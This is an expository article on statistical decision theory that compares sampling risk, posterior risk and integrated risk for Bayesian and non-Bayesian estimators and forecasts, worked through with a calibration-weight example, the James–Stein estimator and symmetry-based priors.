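# Sampling risk and posterior risk as criteria for comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian estimators and forecasters

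## What does each criterion average over?

In statistical decision theory, the risk of a method is its expected loss, a measure of how bad its errors are on average. Statisticians compute that average in two main ways. Sampling risk, also called frequentist risk, averages over the data sets that could have been observed, with the unknown quantity held fixed. Posterior risk averages over the possible values of the unknown quantity, with the observed data held fixed. Both apply to estimators, which guess an unknown quantity, and to forecasting methods, which guess something that has not happened yet. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution for the unknown quantity and non-Bayesian methods do not, so the choice of criterion can affect which method ranks higher.

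Suppose a workshop makes calibration weights. Each piece differs from its nominal mass by a small amount θ, in milligrams, and a balance gives a reading X of that amount, with some error. The sampling risk of an estimator of θ is its average loss over repeated weighings of the same piece, with a new estimate made from each reading. To find the posterior risk, we would weigh every piece the workshop has ever made once, keep only those that gave the current reading, and average the loss over them.

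### The ingredients

The parameter θ is the unknown quantity. We write the data as X before they are observed, when they are still random, and as x afterward. A sampling model contains a probability distribution f(x | θ) for the data for each possible θ. The model is misspecified if none of these distributions generated the data. For now, we assume that one of them did.

A procedure, or decision rule, is a function δ that turns any possible data set into an estimate or a forecast. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, reserves the word "estimator" for this function and "estimate" for the single value it yields on one data set. For example, "halve the reading" is an estimator, and the 1.5 milligrams it gives for a reading of 3 is an estimate. Sampling risk is a property of the whole function, so computing it requires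 knowing what the statistician would have reported for readings that never occurred, whereas posterior risk requires only the estimate from the observed data. Two procedures that give the same estimate on the observed data therefore have the same posterior risk, even if they differ on other data sets.

The loss L(θ, a) measures how bad it is to report a when the truth is θ. Squared error, (θ − a)², is the most common choice, partly because it keeps the algebra short. Absolute error, |θ − a|, penalizes large errors less, and zero–one loss equals 1 for any error, whatever its size. The choice should depend on what the estimate is for. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, complain that the vast majority of empirical studies of economic forecasting assume squared error without much thought about whether it suits the decision.

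A Bayesian also needs a prior, a probability distribution π(θ) for the parameter before the data come in. Bayes' theorem combines it with the sampling model to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data:

π(θ | x) = f(x | θ) π(θ) / m(x), where m(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The denominator m(x) is the density of the data when θ varies according to the prior. In the workshop, the prior could be a tally of how much past pieces differed from their nominal mass. Most problems have no such tally, so the prior expresses what the statistician finds plausible. Robert and Rousseau (2018) argue in *On Bayesian Data Analysis* that a Bayesian need not even believe that the prior matches a real process that produced the parameter, since there may be no true parameter.

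### Three averages of the same loss

In any single case, the loss is one number. If a piece is 1 milligram over and the balance reads 2, the squared-error loss is 1 for reporting the reading and 0 for reporting half of it. If the balance reads 1, the losses are 0 and 1/4. In practice nobody can calculate the actual loss, because θ is unknown, so each criterion replaces it with some kind of average.

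Sampling risk keeps θ and the procedure fixed and averages over the data:

R(θ, δ) = ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) f(x | θ) dx.

The result still depends on θ and is called the risk function. Under squared error, it equals the estimator's variance plus its squared bias (Balakrishnan, 2019, *Intermediate Statistics*). The bias is the difference between the estimator's average value and the true value.

Sampling risk curves usually cross. Randrianarisoa (2026), in *Lecture 3*, gives the example of an estimator that is always some constant θ₀ and does not depend on the data. Its sampling risk is zero when the true value is θ₀, and no sensible estimator can match that. So generally no procedure has the lowest curve everywhere. A weaker ordering is still possible, in which one procedure dominates another if its sampling risk is never higher and is lower for some value of θ. A procedure is admissible if no other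 procedure dominates it. A statistician who wants a single winner can instead choose a minimax procedure, which has the smallest possible worst-case sampling risk.

Posterior risk keeps the data fixed and averages over the parameter:

ρ(π, δ | x) = ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) π(θ | x) dθ.

Once x is observed, posterior risk is a single number, so any two estimates can be ranked. But it depends on the prior, and a different prior may reverse the ranking. A Bayes rule is a procedure that minimises posterior risk for every data set under a stated prior. The procedure depends on the loss. Balakrishnan gives the posterior mean for squared error, the posterior median for absolute error and the posterior mode for zero–one loss.

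Integrated risk averages over both, which leaves only the procedure and the prior fixed:

r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ.

Integrated risk is the average of sampling risk over θ, weighted by the prior. In the workshop, it is the average loss over every piece and every reading. The weights can matter a great deal, since a prior that puts all its mass on the worst value of θ makes integrated risk equal to worst-case sampling risk. No prior can produce a higher integrated risk than this, and *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) uses that fact to bound one quantity through the other.

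That paper also describes sampling risk as the expected loss for somebody who knows θ but has not seen the data, and observes that in practice the situation is the reverse. Ginestet similarly objects that the decision with the lowest sampling risk depends on the unknown θ. Both are right about what the formula conditions on, but the objection has less force against how statisticians use the formula, because they consider the risk at every value of θ rather than plugging in one. A claim of dominance or a bound on the maximum risk holds whatever θ is.

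Posterior risk can also exist where integrated risk does not. Some priors are improper, meaning that their total mass is infinite. The standard example is a flat prior over the real line. Integrated risk generally makes no sense under such a prior because the weights do not sum to one, but posterior risk does if m(x) is finite, since Bayes' theorem then yields a proper posterior. A procedure that minimises posterior risk under an improper prior is called a generalised Bayes rule.

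### A tangle of names

Writers use these terms inconsistently, especially "overall risk". Breuel, in *Review of Bayesian Decision Theory*, tells students to minimise overall risk by minimising the risk at each point x, so the term there means integrated risk. Slides from Montana State University likewise use "overall expected risk" for the risk given x, averaged over x. But people also use "overall risk" for sampling risk, since that too covers every data set that might arise. Similarly, *On Improved Loss Estimation for Shrinkage Estimators* (2012) uses "global evaluation" for the frequentist practice of averaging over all possible observations.

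The term "Bayes risk" is also ambiguous. Randrianarisoa uses it for both the integrated risk of any estimator and the lowest value that integrated risk can reach. Ginestet uses it interchangeably with "posterior loss", reasoning that minimising one amounts to minimising the other. A questioner on Stack Exchange (2018) had seen it used for posterior risk in one place and for integrated risk in another.

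From here on, "sampling risk" means the average loss over data at a fixed θ, and "integrated risk" means the average loss over both data and θ. The term "overall risk" does not refer to either of these.

### One reading of a normal mean

Let the reading X be normal with mean θ and variance 1. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so most pieces lie within a couple of milligrams of their nominal mass. The loss is squared error.

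The prior density times the sampling density is proportional to the exponential of −½[(x − θ)² + θ²], and the bracket equals 2(θ − x/2)² + x²/2. Only the first term involves θ, so the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. Its mean is halfway between the prior mean, 0, and the reading, x, because the prior and the reading have the same variance.

The posterior risk of an estimate a is the posterior average of (θ − a)². This equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance from a to the posterior mean, or 1/2 + (a − x/2)². It is smallest at a = x/2, where it equals 1/2, so the Bayes rule is X/2, half the reading. Reporting the reading itself (a = x) gives a posterior risk of 1/2 + x²/4.

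Sampling risk averages over X with θ fixed. The estimator X has no bias and a variance of 1, so its sampling risk is 1 at every θ. Halving X reduces the variance to 1/4 but introduces a bias of −θ/2, so X/2 has sampling risk 1/4 + θ²/4. Averaging over the prior, under which θ² has mean 1, gives integrated risks of 1 for X and 1/2 for X/2. Randrianarisoa works the same problem with n readings instead of one, where the Bayes rule multiplies the sample mean by n/(n + 1) and has integrated risk 1/(n + 1).

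| Procedure | Sampling risk (θ fixed) | Posterior risk (x fixed) | Integrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, report the reading | 1 | 1/2 + x²/4 | 1 |
| X/2, the Bayes rule | 1/4 + θ²/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, ignore the reading | θ² | 1/2 + x²/4 | 1 |

Under posterior risk, the Bayes rule X/2 does better than X for every reading except x = 0, where the two estimates coincide. The gap grows as the reading moves away from zero, and at x = 4 the posterior risks are 1/2 for X/2 and 4.5 for X. Under sampling risk, the better estimator depends on θ. X/2 does better when θ is within √3 (about 1.73) of zero and worse when θ is farther away. Its sampling risk is a quarter of X's at θ = 0 and two and a half times X's at θ = 3, and it grows without limit as θ moves farther from zero.

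The bottom row is there because ignoring the reading and reporting it have the same posterior risk for every x, since x and 0 are equally far from x/2. They also have the same integrated risk, but their risk functions are very different. If θ were 5, ignoring the reading would give a squared error of 25, while reporting it would give an expected squared error of 1. Under the stated prior, a deviation of 5 almost never happens and the differences in risk average out, but this won't reassure a statistician who doubts the prior.

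Integrated risk is the same whether one averages sampling risk over the prior or posterior risk over the marginal distribution of the readings. Under this prior, that marginal distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so x² averages 2 and X's posterior risk, 1/2 + x²/4, averages 1, as in the table. The equality holds in general and is the main reason the criteria can select the same procedure.

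Changing the prior changes the posterior column but not the sampling column. Under a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean x and variance 1. X is then the generalised Bayes rule, with posterior risk 1, and halving the reading has posterior risk 1 + x²/4. This reverses the ranking of the two estimators, even though the reading and the balance are the same.

### When the target is a future outcome

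A forecaster's loss depends on an outcome y that has not happened yet, so there is one more thing to average over. The sampling risk of a forecasting method, or forecast risk for short, holds θ fixed and averages over both the past data and the future outcome:

∫∫ L(y, δ(x)) f(y | x, θ) f(x | θ) dy dx.

For posterior risk, x stays fixed, and the average runs over the parameter and the outcome together:

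∫∫ L(y, δ(x)) f(y | x, θ) π(θ | x) dy dθ.

Elliott and Timmermann also use expected loss conditional on the data, which is easy to confuse with posterior risk. It holds both x and θ fixed and averages only over the outcome. Under squared error, the forecast that minimises it is the mean of the outcome given the data, but forecasters cannot compute that mean because it depends on the unknown parameters. They use "risk" for the average over both the outcome and past data at fixed θ, which is sampling risk.

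Suppose the workshop will weigh the same piece again tomorrow, and the task is to forecast the new reading Y, normal with mean θ and variance 1. Suppose also that, given θ, the new reading is independent of the old one. The forecast error splits into two parts:

Y − δ(X) = (Y − θ) + (θ − δ(X)).

Square it and average with θ fixed. The first part contributes 1, the variance of tomorrow's reading. The second contributes R(θ, δ), the sampling risk of δ as an estimator of θ. The cross term vanishes, because Y − θ averages zero and is independent of anything computed from X. Hence

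forecast risk = 1 + R(θ, δ).

Forecasting with X has sampling risk 2, and forecasting with X/2 has sampling risk 5/4 + θ²/4. In both, 1 comes from noise that no forecaster can avoid, and the rest is estimation error. The same split holds with x fixed, where the posterior risk is 3/2 + x²/4 for forecasting with x and 3/2 for forecasting with x/2.

Adding the same positive constant to every risk does not change the procedures' ranking, but it brings the ratios between their risks closer to 1. At θ = 0, reporting the reading as an estimate of θ has four times the risk of halving it. As forecasts of tomorrow's reading, halving and reporting have risks of 1.25 and 2, a ratio of 1.6.

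This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the balance has a slow drift, so that today's error and tomorrow's have correlation c, the cross term is no longer zero and forecasting with X has risk 2 − 2c. Part of today's error then helps predict tomorrow's reading, so estimating θ well is no longer the same problem as forecasting well.

Elliott and Timmermann derive the corresponding split for linear regression, where a forecaster estimates k coefficients by least squares from T past observations. With independent, normally distributed data and noise variance σ², forecast risk is approximately σ²(1 + k/T). As T grows, the σ²k/T term shrinks toward zero and only σ² remains. (With one observation and one unknown mean, the formula gives 2, as above.) On the observations used for the fit, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − k/T), so extra coefficients can appear to improve forecasts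 while making them worse. With ten coefficients and a hundred observations, the expected squared error is 0.9σ² on the fitted data and about 1.1σ² on new data. Elliott and Timmermann add that, because of estimation error, a simpler and misspecified model can forecast better than the true model with estimated coefficients.

A forecaster may instead issue a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the outcome. The loss is then usually called a scoring rule. A plug-in forecast treats an estimate as if it were the true parameter. In the example, plugging in X gives a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1 for tomorrow's reading. The Bayesian predictive distribution averages over the posterior instead. It is normal with mean x/2 and variance 3/2, where the extra 1/2 comes from the remaining uncertainty about θ.

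### Where the two criteria came from

Sampling risk as a general criterion goes back to Abraham Wald, whose 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one decision problem. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds the main concepts of decision theory already in that paper, including loss and risk functions, Bayes solutions, minimax solutions and admissibility, though not always under these names. Wald called the loss function a "weight function", and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, explained its value as the loss from making a given decision when a given distribution is true.

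In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, based on lectures he gave at the University of Notre Dame in 1941, Wald (1942) imagines two statisticians who test the same hypothesis on each of a large number of samples, each following a different rule. He then compares their records of right and wrong answers. This comparison judges each rule by its performance over the long run of samples and gives no single sample special standing.

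In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) defends this outlook and stresses that Wald evaluated procedures as plans chosen before anyone sees the data. Wald's theory used priors largely as a means to an end. According to Schneeweiss, its ultimate goal was to find minimax solutions, and Bayes solutions were important to it even where the parameter was not random or its prior was unknown.

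Later Bayesians reversed the order of work. In what Manski calls conditional Bayes decision making, the statistician first updates the prior to a posterior, without reference to any decision, and then chooses the action with the best posterior expectation. Doing this for every possible data set solves Wald's problem of minimising integrated risk, but in practice the statistician does it only for the data observed. According to Manski, the early development of Wald's theory ended around the 1970s, except for the conditional Bayes branch, which kept growing as a separate field no longer connected to Wald's frequentist idea of averaging over samples.

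## When do the two criteria choose the same procedure?

A procedure that minimises posterior risk for every data set also minimises integrated risk, which is sampling risk averaged over the prior. The proof swaps the order of the averages over the data and over θ, then minimises for each dataset separately. Because the result concerns only the average over the prior, it does not guarantee low sampling risk at any particular value of θ.

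### Swapping the order of the averages

Written out in full, integrated risk is

r(π, δ) = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) f(x | θ) dx ] π(θ) dθ.

The bracket is the sampling risk at θ. Bayes' theorem, rearranged, gives f(x | θ) π(θ) = π(θ | x) m(x), since both sides are the joint density of the parameter and the data. Substituting the right side and integrating over θ first gives

r(π, δ) = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) π(θ | x) dθ ] m(x) dx = ∫ ρ(π, δ | x) m(x) dx.

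The bracket is now the posterior risk at x, so integrated risk is posterior risk averaged over the marginal distribution of the data. Fubini's theorem allows the change in the order of integration if the double integral of the loss's absolute value is finite, and Tonelli's theorem allows it for any nonnegative loss.

In the second form, the bracket at a given x depends on the procedure only through the value δ(x). The estimate for a reading of 2 has no effect on the bracket for a reading of 3, so each bracket can be minimised separately. If δ* minimises posterior risk at every x, then ρ(π, δ* | x) ≤ ρ(π, δ | x) for any other procedure δ. The density m(x) is never negative, so multiplying both sides by m(x) and integrating over x gives r(π, δ*) ≤ r(π, δ). In *Bayes estimators*, Hoff (2013) constructs the procedure by finding the best decision for each observed x and then collecting these decisions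 into a function.

Conversely, if a procedure has the lowest possible integrated risk and that risk is finite, it also minimizes posterior risk, except possibly on data sets with total probability zero. If its posterior risk were not minimal on some group of data sets with positive probability, better estimates for those data sets would lower the integrated risk.

The workshop example confirms the identity for any multiple of the reading, cX. The sampling risk of cX is c² + (1 − c)²θ², and since θ² averages 1 under the prior, its integrated risk is c² + (1 − c)². Its posterior risk is 1/2 + (c − 1/2)²x², and since x² averages 2 under the marginal distribution, the average is 1/2 + 2(c − 1/2)². Both expressions equal 2c² − 2c + 1, which is smallest at c = 1/2. For an arbitrary procedure δ, the integrated risk is 1/2 plus the average of (δ(X) − X/2)², so the excess risk depends only on how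 far δ(X) is from half the reading.

### What can go wrong with the prior or the loss

The two calculations must use the same prior. Suppose the statistician uses a prior variance of 1, and therefore halves the reading, but the deviations of the workshop's pieces actually have a variance of 4. Halving the reading then has an average sampling risk of 1/4 + 4/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the 1 from reporting the reading unchanged. The Bayes rule for the correct variance multiplies the reading by 0.8 and has an average sampling risk of 0.8. More readings per piece usually shrink such differences. Robert and Rousseau's remark that Bayes estimates are often optimal in the frequentist sense refers to sampling risk averaged over the prior that produced the estimates.

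Integrated risk must also be finite for at least one procedure. It can be infinite even when the prior is proper and posterior risk is finite at every x. *Lecture 11* (Balakrishnan, 2016) considers squared error multiplied by a positive weight w(θ), for which the Bayes rule is the posterior mean of θw(θ) divided by the posterior mean of w(θ). If the weight is exp(θ²/2), errors on pieces far from nominal count much more heavily. This weight cancels the exponential factor in the standard normal prior density, so the calculation proceeds as if the prior were flat. Posterior risk is finite and smallest at a = x, so the best action is always to report the reading. But every procedure has infinite integrated risk, so integrated risk cannot rank them.

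### Agreement on the winner only

The identity is about the procedure with the lowest risk. The criteria can still rank other procedures differently, even with one proper prior and finite risks. For example, the estimator X, which reports the reading, has integrated risk 1. The constant estimate 1, which ignores the reading, has sampling risk (θ − 1)², which averages 2 under the prior, so X is better on average. But the constant's posterior risk is 1/2 + (1 − x/2)², and X's is 1/2 + x²/4. The first minus the second is 1 − x, so the constant has the lower posterior risk when the reading exceeds 1.

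| | X | Constant 1 | X up to 1, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior risk at x = −2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Posterior risk at x = 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior risk at x = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Posterior risk at x = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior risk at x = 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated risk | 1 | 2 | about 0.80 |

At x = 2, the constant equals the posterior mean, so no estimate can do better. Readings above 1 occur about 24% of the time under the marginal distribution, and the constant's advantage at those readings does not make up for its losses at the others.

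Someone who accepts the prior should therefore commit to X when choosing between the two procedures before the weighing. If the balance has already shown 2 and the choice is between reporting 2 and reporting 1, the same person should report 1. These decisions are consistent because they solve different problems. The conflict arises only when the person must use one procedure for every reading. As the last column of the table shows, reporting the reading when it is at most 1 and the constant when it is above 1 has lower integrated risk than either procedure alone.

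Once the data are in, and if every action is available, minimising integrated risk adds nothing to minimising posterior risk. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes James Berger, a leading Bayesian, who wrote in a textbook that wanting to minimise integrated risk would seem "rather bizarre" to someone who conditions on the data. Manski replies that a decision about how to collect data must come before the data, and that Berger recognised this in a later chapter.

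Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, agree that such a decision requires averaging over both the data and the parameter. In one of their examples, a classical estimator has sampling risk √θ/n with n observations. No sample size keeps this risk below a fixed limit for every θ, so they average √θ over a prior and use the average to choose n. The workshop could choose its number of weighings in a similar way. With n weighings per piece, the Bayes rule has integrated risk 1/(n + 1). If each weighing adds 0.01 to the loss, the total, 1/(n + 1) + 0.01n, is smallest at nine weighings.

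### Choosing from a limited set of procedures

Any rule that limits the available procedures can have the same effect as the forced choice between X and the constant. Minimising posterior risk separately at each x works only if the estimate at one x can be chosen independently of the estimates at the others. If a restriction links them, the best actions at each x may together form a procedure that is not permitted.

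Suppose the workshop allows only a fixed correction to the balance, so the estimator must be X + b with the same b for every reading. Its integrated risk is 1 + b², which is lowest at b = 0. But posterior risk is lowest with b = −1 at x = 2 and with b = +1 at x = −2. Choosing b after each weighing to minimize posterior risk halves every reading, which is not a fixed correction. According to Manski, the two criteria can also disagree in studies of treatment choice by Kitagawa and Tetenov and by Athey and Wager, who constrain the set of decision functions. The procedure with the best average welfare in such a set need not prescribe the action with the best posterior expected welfare.

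A restriction can also apply to sampling risk itself. In restricted risk Bayes, which Bayarri and Berger describe, the statistician has a prior but may use only procedures whose sampling risk meets some constraint. Any upper limit on sampling risk rules out X/2, whose sampling risk is unbounded. One simple alternative is to halve the reading but never move it by more than 1 milligram, so a reading of 1.6 becomes 0.8 and a reading of 4 becomes 3. Its sampling risk never exceeds 2. Its integrated risk is about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the Bayes rule, and its posterior risk at x = 4 is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the Bayes rule.

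A statistician who trusts the prior has no reason to accept even an increase as small as 0.03, but for one who half trusts it, the increase is worth accepting in exchange for a cap on the worst case. The cap applies to an average over readings at each θ, so nobody can check it from the estimate at a single reading.

### Priors with infinite mass

Under a flat prior, the identity fails because integrated risk is undefined and m(x) is no longer a probability density. For a single normal observation, m(x) equals 1 for every real x. A generalised Bayes rule therefore minimises posterior risk at every x, but this guarantees nothing about its sampling risk. With enough parameters, the two criteria can conflict completely.

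Suppose the workshop weighs p different pieces once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The readings form a vector X with mean θ, and the loss is the sum of squared estimation errors over the p pieces. Under a flat prior, the posterior for θ given readings x is normal with mean x and variance 1 for each piece, so the posterior risk of an estimate a is p + ‖a − x‖², where ‖·‖² denotes a sum of squares. This is smallest at a = x, so reporting the readings is the generalised Bayes rule. Its posterior risk and sampling risk both equal p.

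Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that some other estimator dominates this one when p is at least three. As Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) recount, his estimators multiplied X by 1 − a/(‖X‖² + b), with a small enough and b large enough. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, then gave an explicit estimator and its exact risk:

δ(X) = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X.

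The James–Stein estimator shrinks all the readings toward zero by the same factor. If ten readings have squares that sum to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Shrinking helps because random errors tend to make the vector of readings too long. On average, ‖X‖² exceeds ‖θ‖² by p.

To find the risk, replace p − 2 by a constant b and expand the squared error of X − bX/‖X‖². The term ‖X − θ‖² averages p, and the term in b² is b²/‖X‖². The cross term is −2b times (X − θ)·X/‖X‖². James and Stein show by direct integration that (X − θ)·X/‖X‖² has the same average as (p − 2)/‖X‖². The sampling risk is therefore

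p − [2(p − 2)b − b²] E(1/‖X‖²).

The bracket is largest at b = p − 2, whatever θ is, which gives

R(θ, δ) = p − (p − 2)² E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)],

where K is a random count with a Poisson distribution of mean ‖θ‖²/2. The quantity subtracted is always positive, so the risk is below p at every θ.

In ten dimensions, reporting the readings has risk 10 whatever the true deviations are. If every piece is exactly nominal, K is always zero, and the James–Stein risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. This risk rises to about 6.2 when the squared deviations sum to 10 and to about 9.4 when they sum to 100, and it approaches 10 as the sum grows. The improvement is guaranteed only for the expected total loss, and the expected error on an individual piece can still go up. James and Stein also show that the result requires neither normal errors nor an unbounded loss. Their estimator is also inadmissible, though they thought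 it unlikely that any estimator treating all directions alike would be appreciably better.

Under the flat prior, the James–Stein estimator has posterior risk p + (p − 2)²/‖x‖². For ten readings whose squares sum to 20, this is 13.2, compared with 10 for using the readings themselves as the estimates. The James–Stein estimator has higher posterior risk for every data set, even though it has lower sampling risk for every θ. A proper prior with finite integrated risks could not produce this result, because averaging the sampling risks over θ and averaging the posterior risks over the data would give the same difference in integrated risk. Under the flat prior, integrating the difference in loss over the data first gives a negative number for every θ, while integrating over θ first gives a positive number for every x. The double integral does not converge absolutely, so Fubini's theorem does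 not apply.

Wald took this step in his 1939 paper when he tried to prove that the natural estimator of a single location parameter is admissible. James and Stein complain that he changed the order of integration without comment. Later authors proved his conclusion in one dimension under suitable conditions. James and Stein sketch a proof for two dimensions, but the result is false in three or more.

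How much this matters to a Bayesian depends on what the flat prior stands for. If it approximates a very wide proper prior, reporting the readings as estimates raises the integrated risk very little. With ten pieces and a prior variance of 99 for each, the integrated risks are 9.90 for the Bayes rule, 9.92 for James–Stein and 10 for the readings. With a prior variance of 1, they are 5, 6 and 10. Using a flat prior for convenience is dangerous when the parameters actually lie close together. Bayarri and Berger credit Stein's result with starting a large literature on better priors for problems with many parameters.

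### Exact agreement through symmetry

In some problems, an improper prior gives posterior risks that exactly equal the sampling risks. In the example of a single piece, resetting the zero of the balance adds c to θ and to every reading. An estimator is equivariant if its estimate also changes by c. With one reading X, the equivariant estimators are those of the form X + b, where b is a constant.

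Let X = θ + U, where the distribution of the error U does not depend on θ, and let the loss depend only on the estimation error a − θ. With θ fixed, an equivariant estimator δ has error δ(θ + U) − θ = δ(U). With x fixed and a flat prior on θ, the posterior distribution of θ is that of x − U, so the error is δ(x) − (x − U), which also equals δ(U). Sampling risk and posterior risk therefore average the same loss over the same distribution, and they are equal for every θ and x. For example, if U has mean 0 and variance 1, both risks of the estimator X + b under squared error are 1 + b².

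The general version needs a group, which is a set of transformations that includes the inverse of each one and the result of applying any two in succession. Label each parameter value by the transformation that carries a reference value to it. A right-Haar prior ν then satisfies

ν(Ag) = ν(A)

for every set A of parameter values and every transformation g, where Ag contains the products ag for all a in A. *Quantum Mechanics from Focusing and Symmetry* (2008) notes that this measure is unique, up to a constant factor, if the group can carry any parameter value to any other. For shifts, the condition means that intervals of equal length have equal mass, so the prior is flat. For changes of scale, the interval from 1 to 2 must have the same mass as the interval from 10 to 20, so the density is proportional to 1/σ.

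When location and scale are both unknown, the right-Haar density is also 1/σ, but the left-Haar density, defined by multiplying by g on the left, is 1/σ². Bayarri and Berger report that in problems with such a group structure, the right-Haar density typically yields admissible estimators and the left-Haar density typically does not. The right-Haar result has exceptions, such as the three-dimensional normal mean.

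Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2013), in *Fiducial Theory and Optimal Inference*, prove the equality of risks for general groups without mentioning a prior. They solve the data-generating equation for θ, as in θ = x − U above, and call the resulting distribution fiducial, a term from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Their *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2015) explains that this distribution is the same as the posterior under the right-Haar prior.

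Taraldsen and Lindqvist show that, with several readings, posterior risk equals sampling risk averaged only over samples with the same differences between readings. Shifting the whole sample leaves these differences unchanged, and they may show how informative the sample is. Suppose the errors are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and two readings lie a distance s apart. The posterior risk of their midpoint is (1 − s)²/12, which averages to the overall sampling risk of 1/24. The same equivariant estimator is still best under both criteria, because the risk can be minimised separately for each set of differences.

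For the two criteria to agree, the loss must also respect the symmetry. Take five independent lifetimes from an exponential distribution with mean θ, and let Y be their average. Under the right-Haar prior, proportional to 1/θ, the posterior mean is 5Y/4, which minimises posterior risk for squared error. But 5Y/6 has the lowest sampling risk at every θ among multiples of Y. The criteria disagree because squared error changes when the unit of time changes. Under relative squared error, (a/θ − 1)², they agree on 5Y/6, whose sampling and posterior risks are both 1/6, compared with 3/8 for 5Y/4. *Fiducial Inference and Decision Theory* (Taraldsen and Lindquist, 2021) gives a general formula that yields 5Y/4 here even for relative squared error, but this is a slip, since 5Y/4 has the higher risk under that loss.

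Under symmetry, the two criteria agree only among equivariant estimators, so their agreement does not conflict with Stein's result. In ten dimensions, using the readings themselves as the estimates is the best shift-equivariant estimator under both criteria. The James–Stein estimator is not shift-equivariant, because it shrinks the readings toward a particular point, and moving the zero of the scale changes how much it shrinks them.

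Reporting the readings is still minimax, meaning that no procedure has a lower worst-case risk. *A Gaussian sequence approach for proving minimaxity* (Maruyama and Strawderman, 2018) uses normal priors of increasing variance to prove that the best equivariant estimator of a location parameter is minimax under squared error. For one reading X and prior variance τ², the Bayes rule has integrated risk τ²/(1 + τ²), which approaches 1 as τ² grows. No procedure has a lower integrated risk than the Bayes rule, and a procedure's worst-case risk is never below its integrated risk. So no procedure can have a worst-case risk below 1, which is the worst-case risk of X.

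Some symmetric problems have a right-Haar prior with finite mass. For example, the possible directions of a compass needle form a circle, and the uniform prior on that circle has total mass 1. An argument in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2026) applies here. An equivariant estimator has the same sampling risk in every direction, so that risk equals its average over the prior. The Bayes rule has the lowest average risk of all estimators and is itself equivariant, so its risk in every direction is at most that of any other equivariant estimator. Because the prior is proper, no estimator, equivariant or not, can have lower sampling risk than the Bayes rule in every direction.

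## Why use sampling risk when no posterior is available?

Posterior risk can't be calculated without a posterior, which many comparisons lack. A method such as least squares has no prior to update with Bayes' theorem. Before an experiment, there are no data to condition on. In some models, the posterior is defined but would take too long to compute. Statisticians can use sampling risk in all of these situations, though they often use a prior at a later step.

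### Scoring a method that has no prior

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, and least squares picks the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For a single weighing in the workshop, both give the reading X as the estimate. Neither method uses a prior, so computing a posterior risk for X requires a prior from elsewhere.

Under squared error, posterior risk is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean. The variance is the same for every estimate, so only the distance affects the ranking, and it is zero for the borrowed prior's own Bayes rule. Under any other loss, the prior's Bayes rule for that loss also has the lowest posterior risk, by definition. A rival can therefore at best tie with it, however well the rival would do on real pieces.

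Suppose the balance reads 2. The table gives the posterior risks of three estimates under three priors. The two normal priors have variance 1.

| Procedure and its estimate at x = 2 | Prior centred at 0 | Prior centred at 4 | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/2, which gives 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| X, which gives 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (X + 4)/2, which gives 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each procedure wins under one prior. Any estimate a can win at this reading, because a is the posterior mean under a normal prior with variance 1 and centre 2a − 2. A Bayesian method can also lose, as X/2 is a Bayes rule but does much worse than X under the prior centred at 4. The method that uses the scorer's prior is guaranteed to win, so scoring a Bayesian method under its own prior does not test it.

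A borrowed prior is less of a problem when both sides accept it. If the workshop has a reliable tally of past deviations, someone who reports the reading unchanged has little reason to reject a posterior based on that tally. An agreed prior also lets us rank two non-Bayesian methods by how close their estimates are to the posterior mean.

An expert's judgement is harder to score. Suppose a technician notices a chip in the piece and estimates its deviation as −1, although the balance reads 2. Under the prior centred at 0, this estimate has a posterior risk of 4.5. But that posterior conditions only on the reading, so using it to score the estimate counts the technician's knowledge of the chip as error. A better posterior would also condition on the technician's report, which requires a model of how accurate the technician is.

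Nobody can write down what the technician would report for every possible reading, so the sampling risk has no formula either. But the workshop can measure it by giving the technician reference pieces of known mass and averaging the losses at each value of θ.

Calculating the sampling risk of the three procedures in the table requires only the sampling model. The risk is 1 for X, 1/4 + θ²/4 for X/2 and 1/4 + (θ − 4)²/4 for (X + 4)/2. Someone whose prior is centred at 0 and someone whose prior is centred at 4 will agree on all three formulas. This agreement is the main reason comparisons between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods usually rest on sampling risk. People can still dispute the sampling model, which here assumes normal errors with a known variance, but the methods under comparison often share it.

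### A final ranking still needs weights

Without a prior, there may be no overall winner. At θ = 0 the sampling risks are 1 for X, 0.25 for X/2 and 4.25 for (X + 4)/2, and at θ = 4 the last two are swapped. A Bayesian can reply that choosing an overall winner requires deciding how much each value of θ matters, and that these weights function as a prior.

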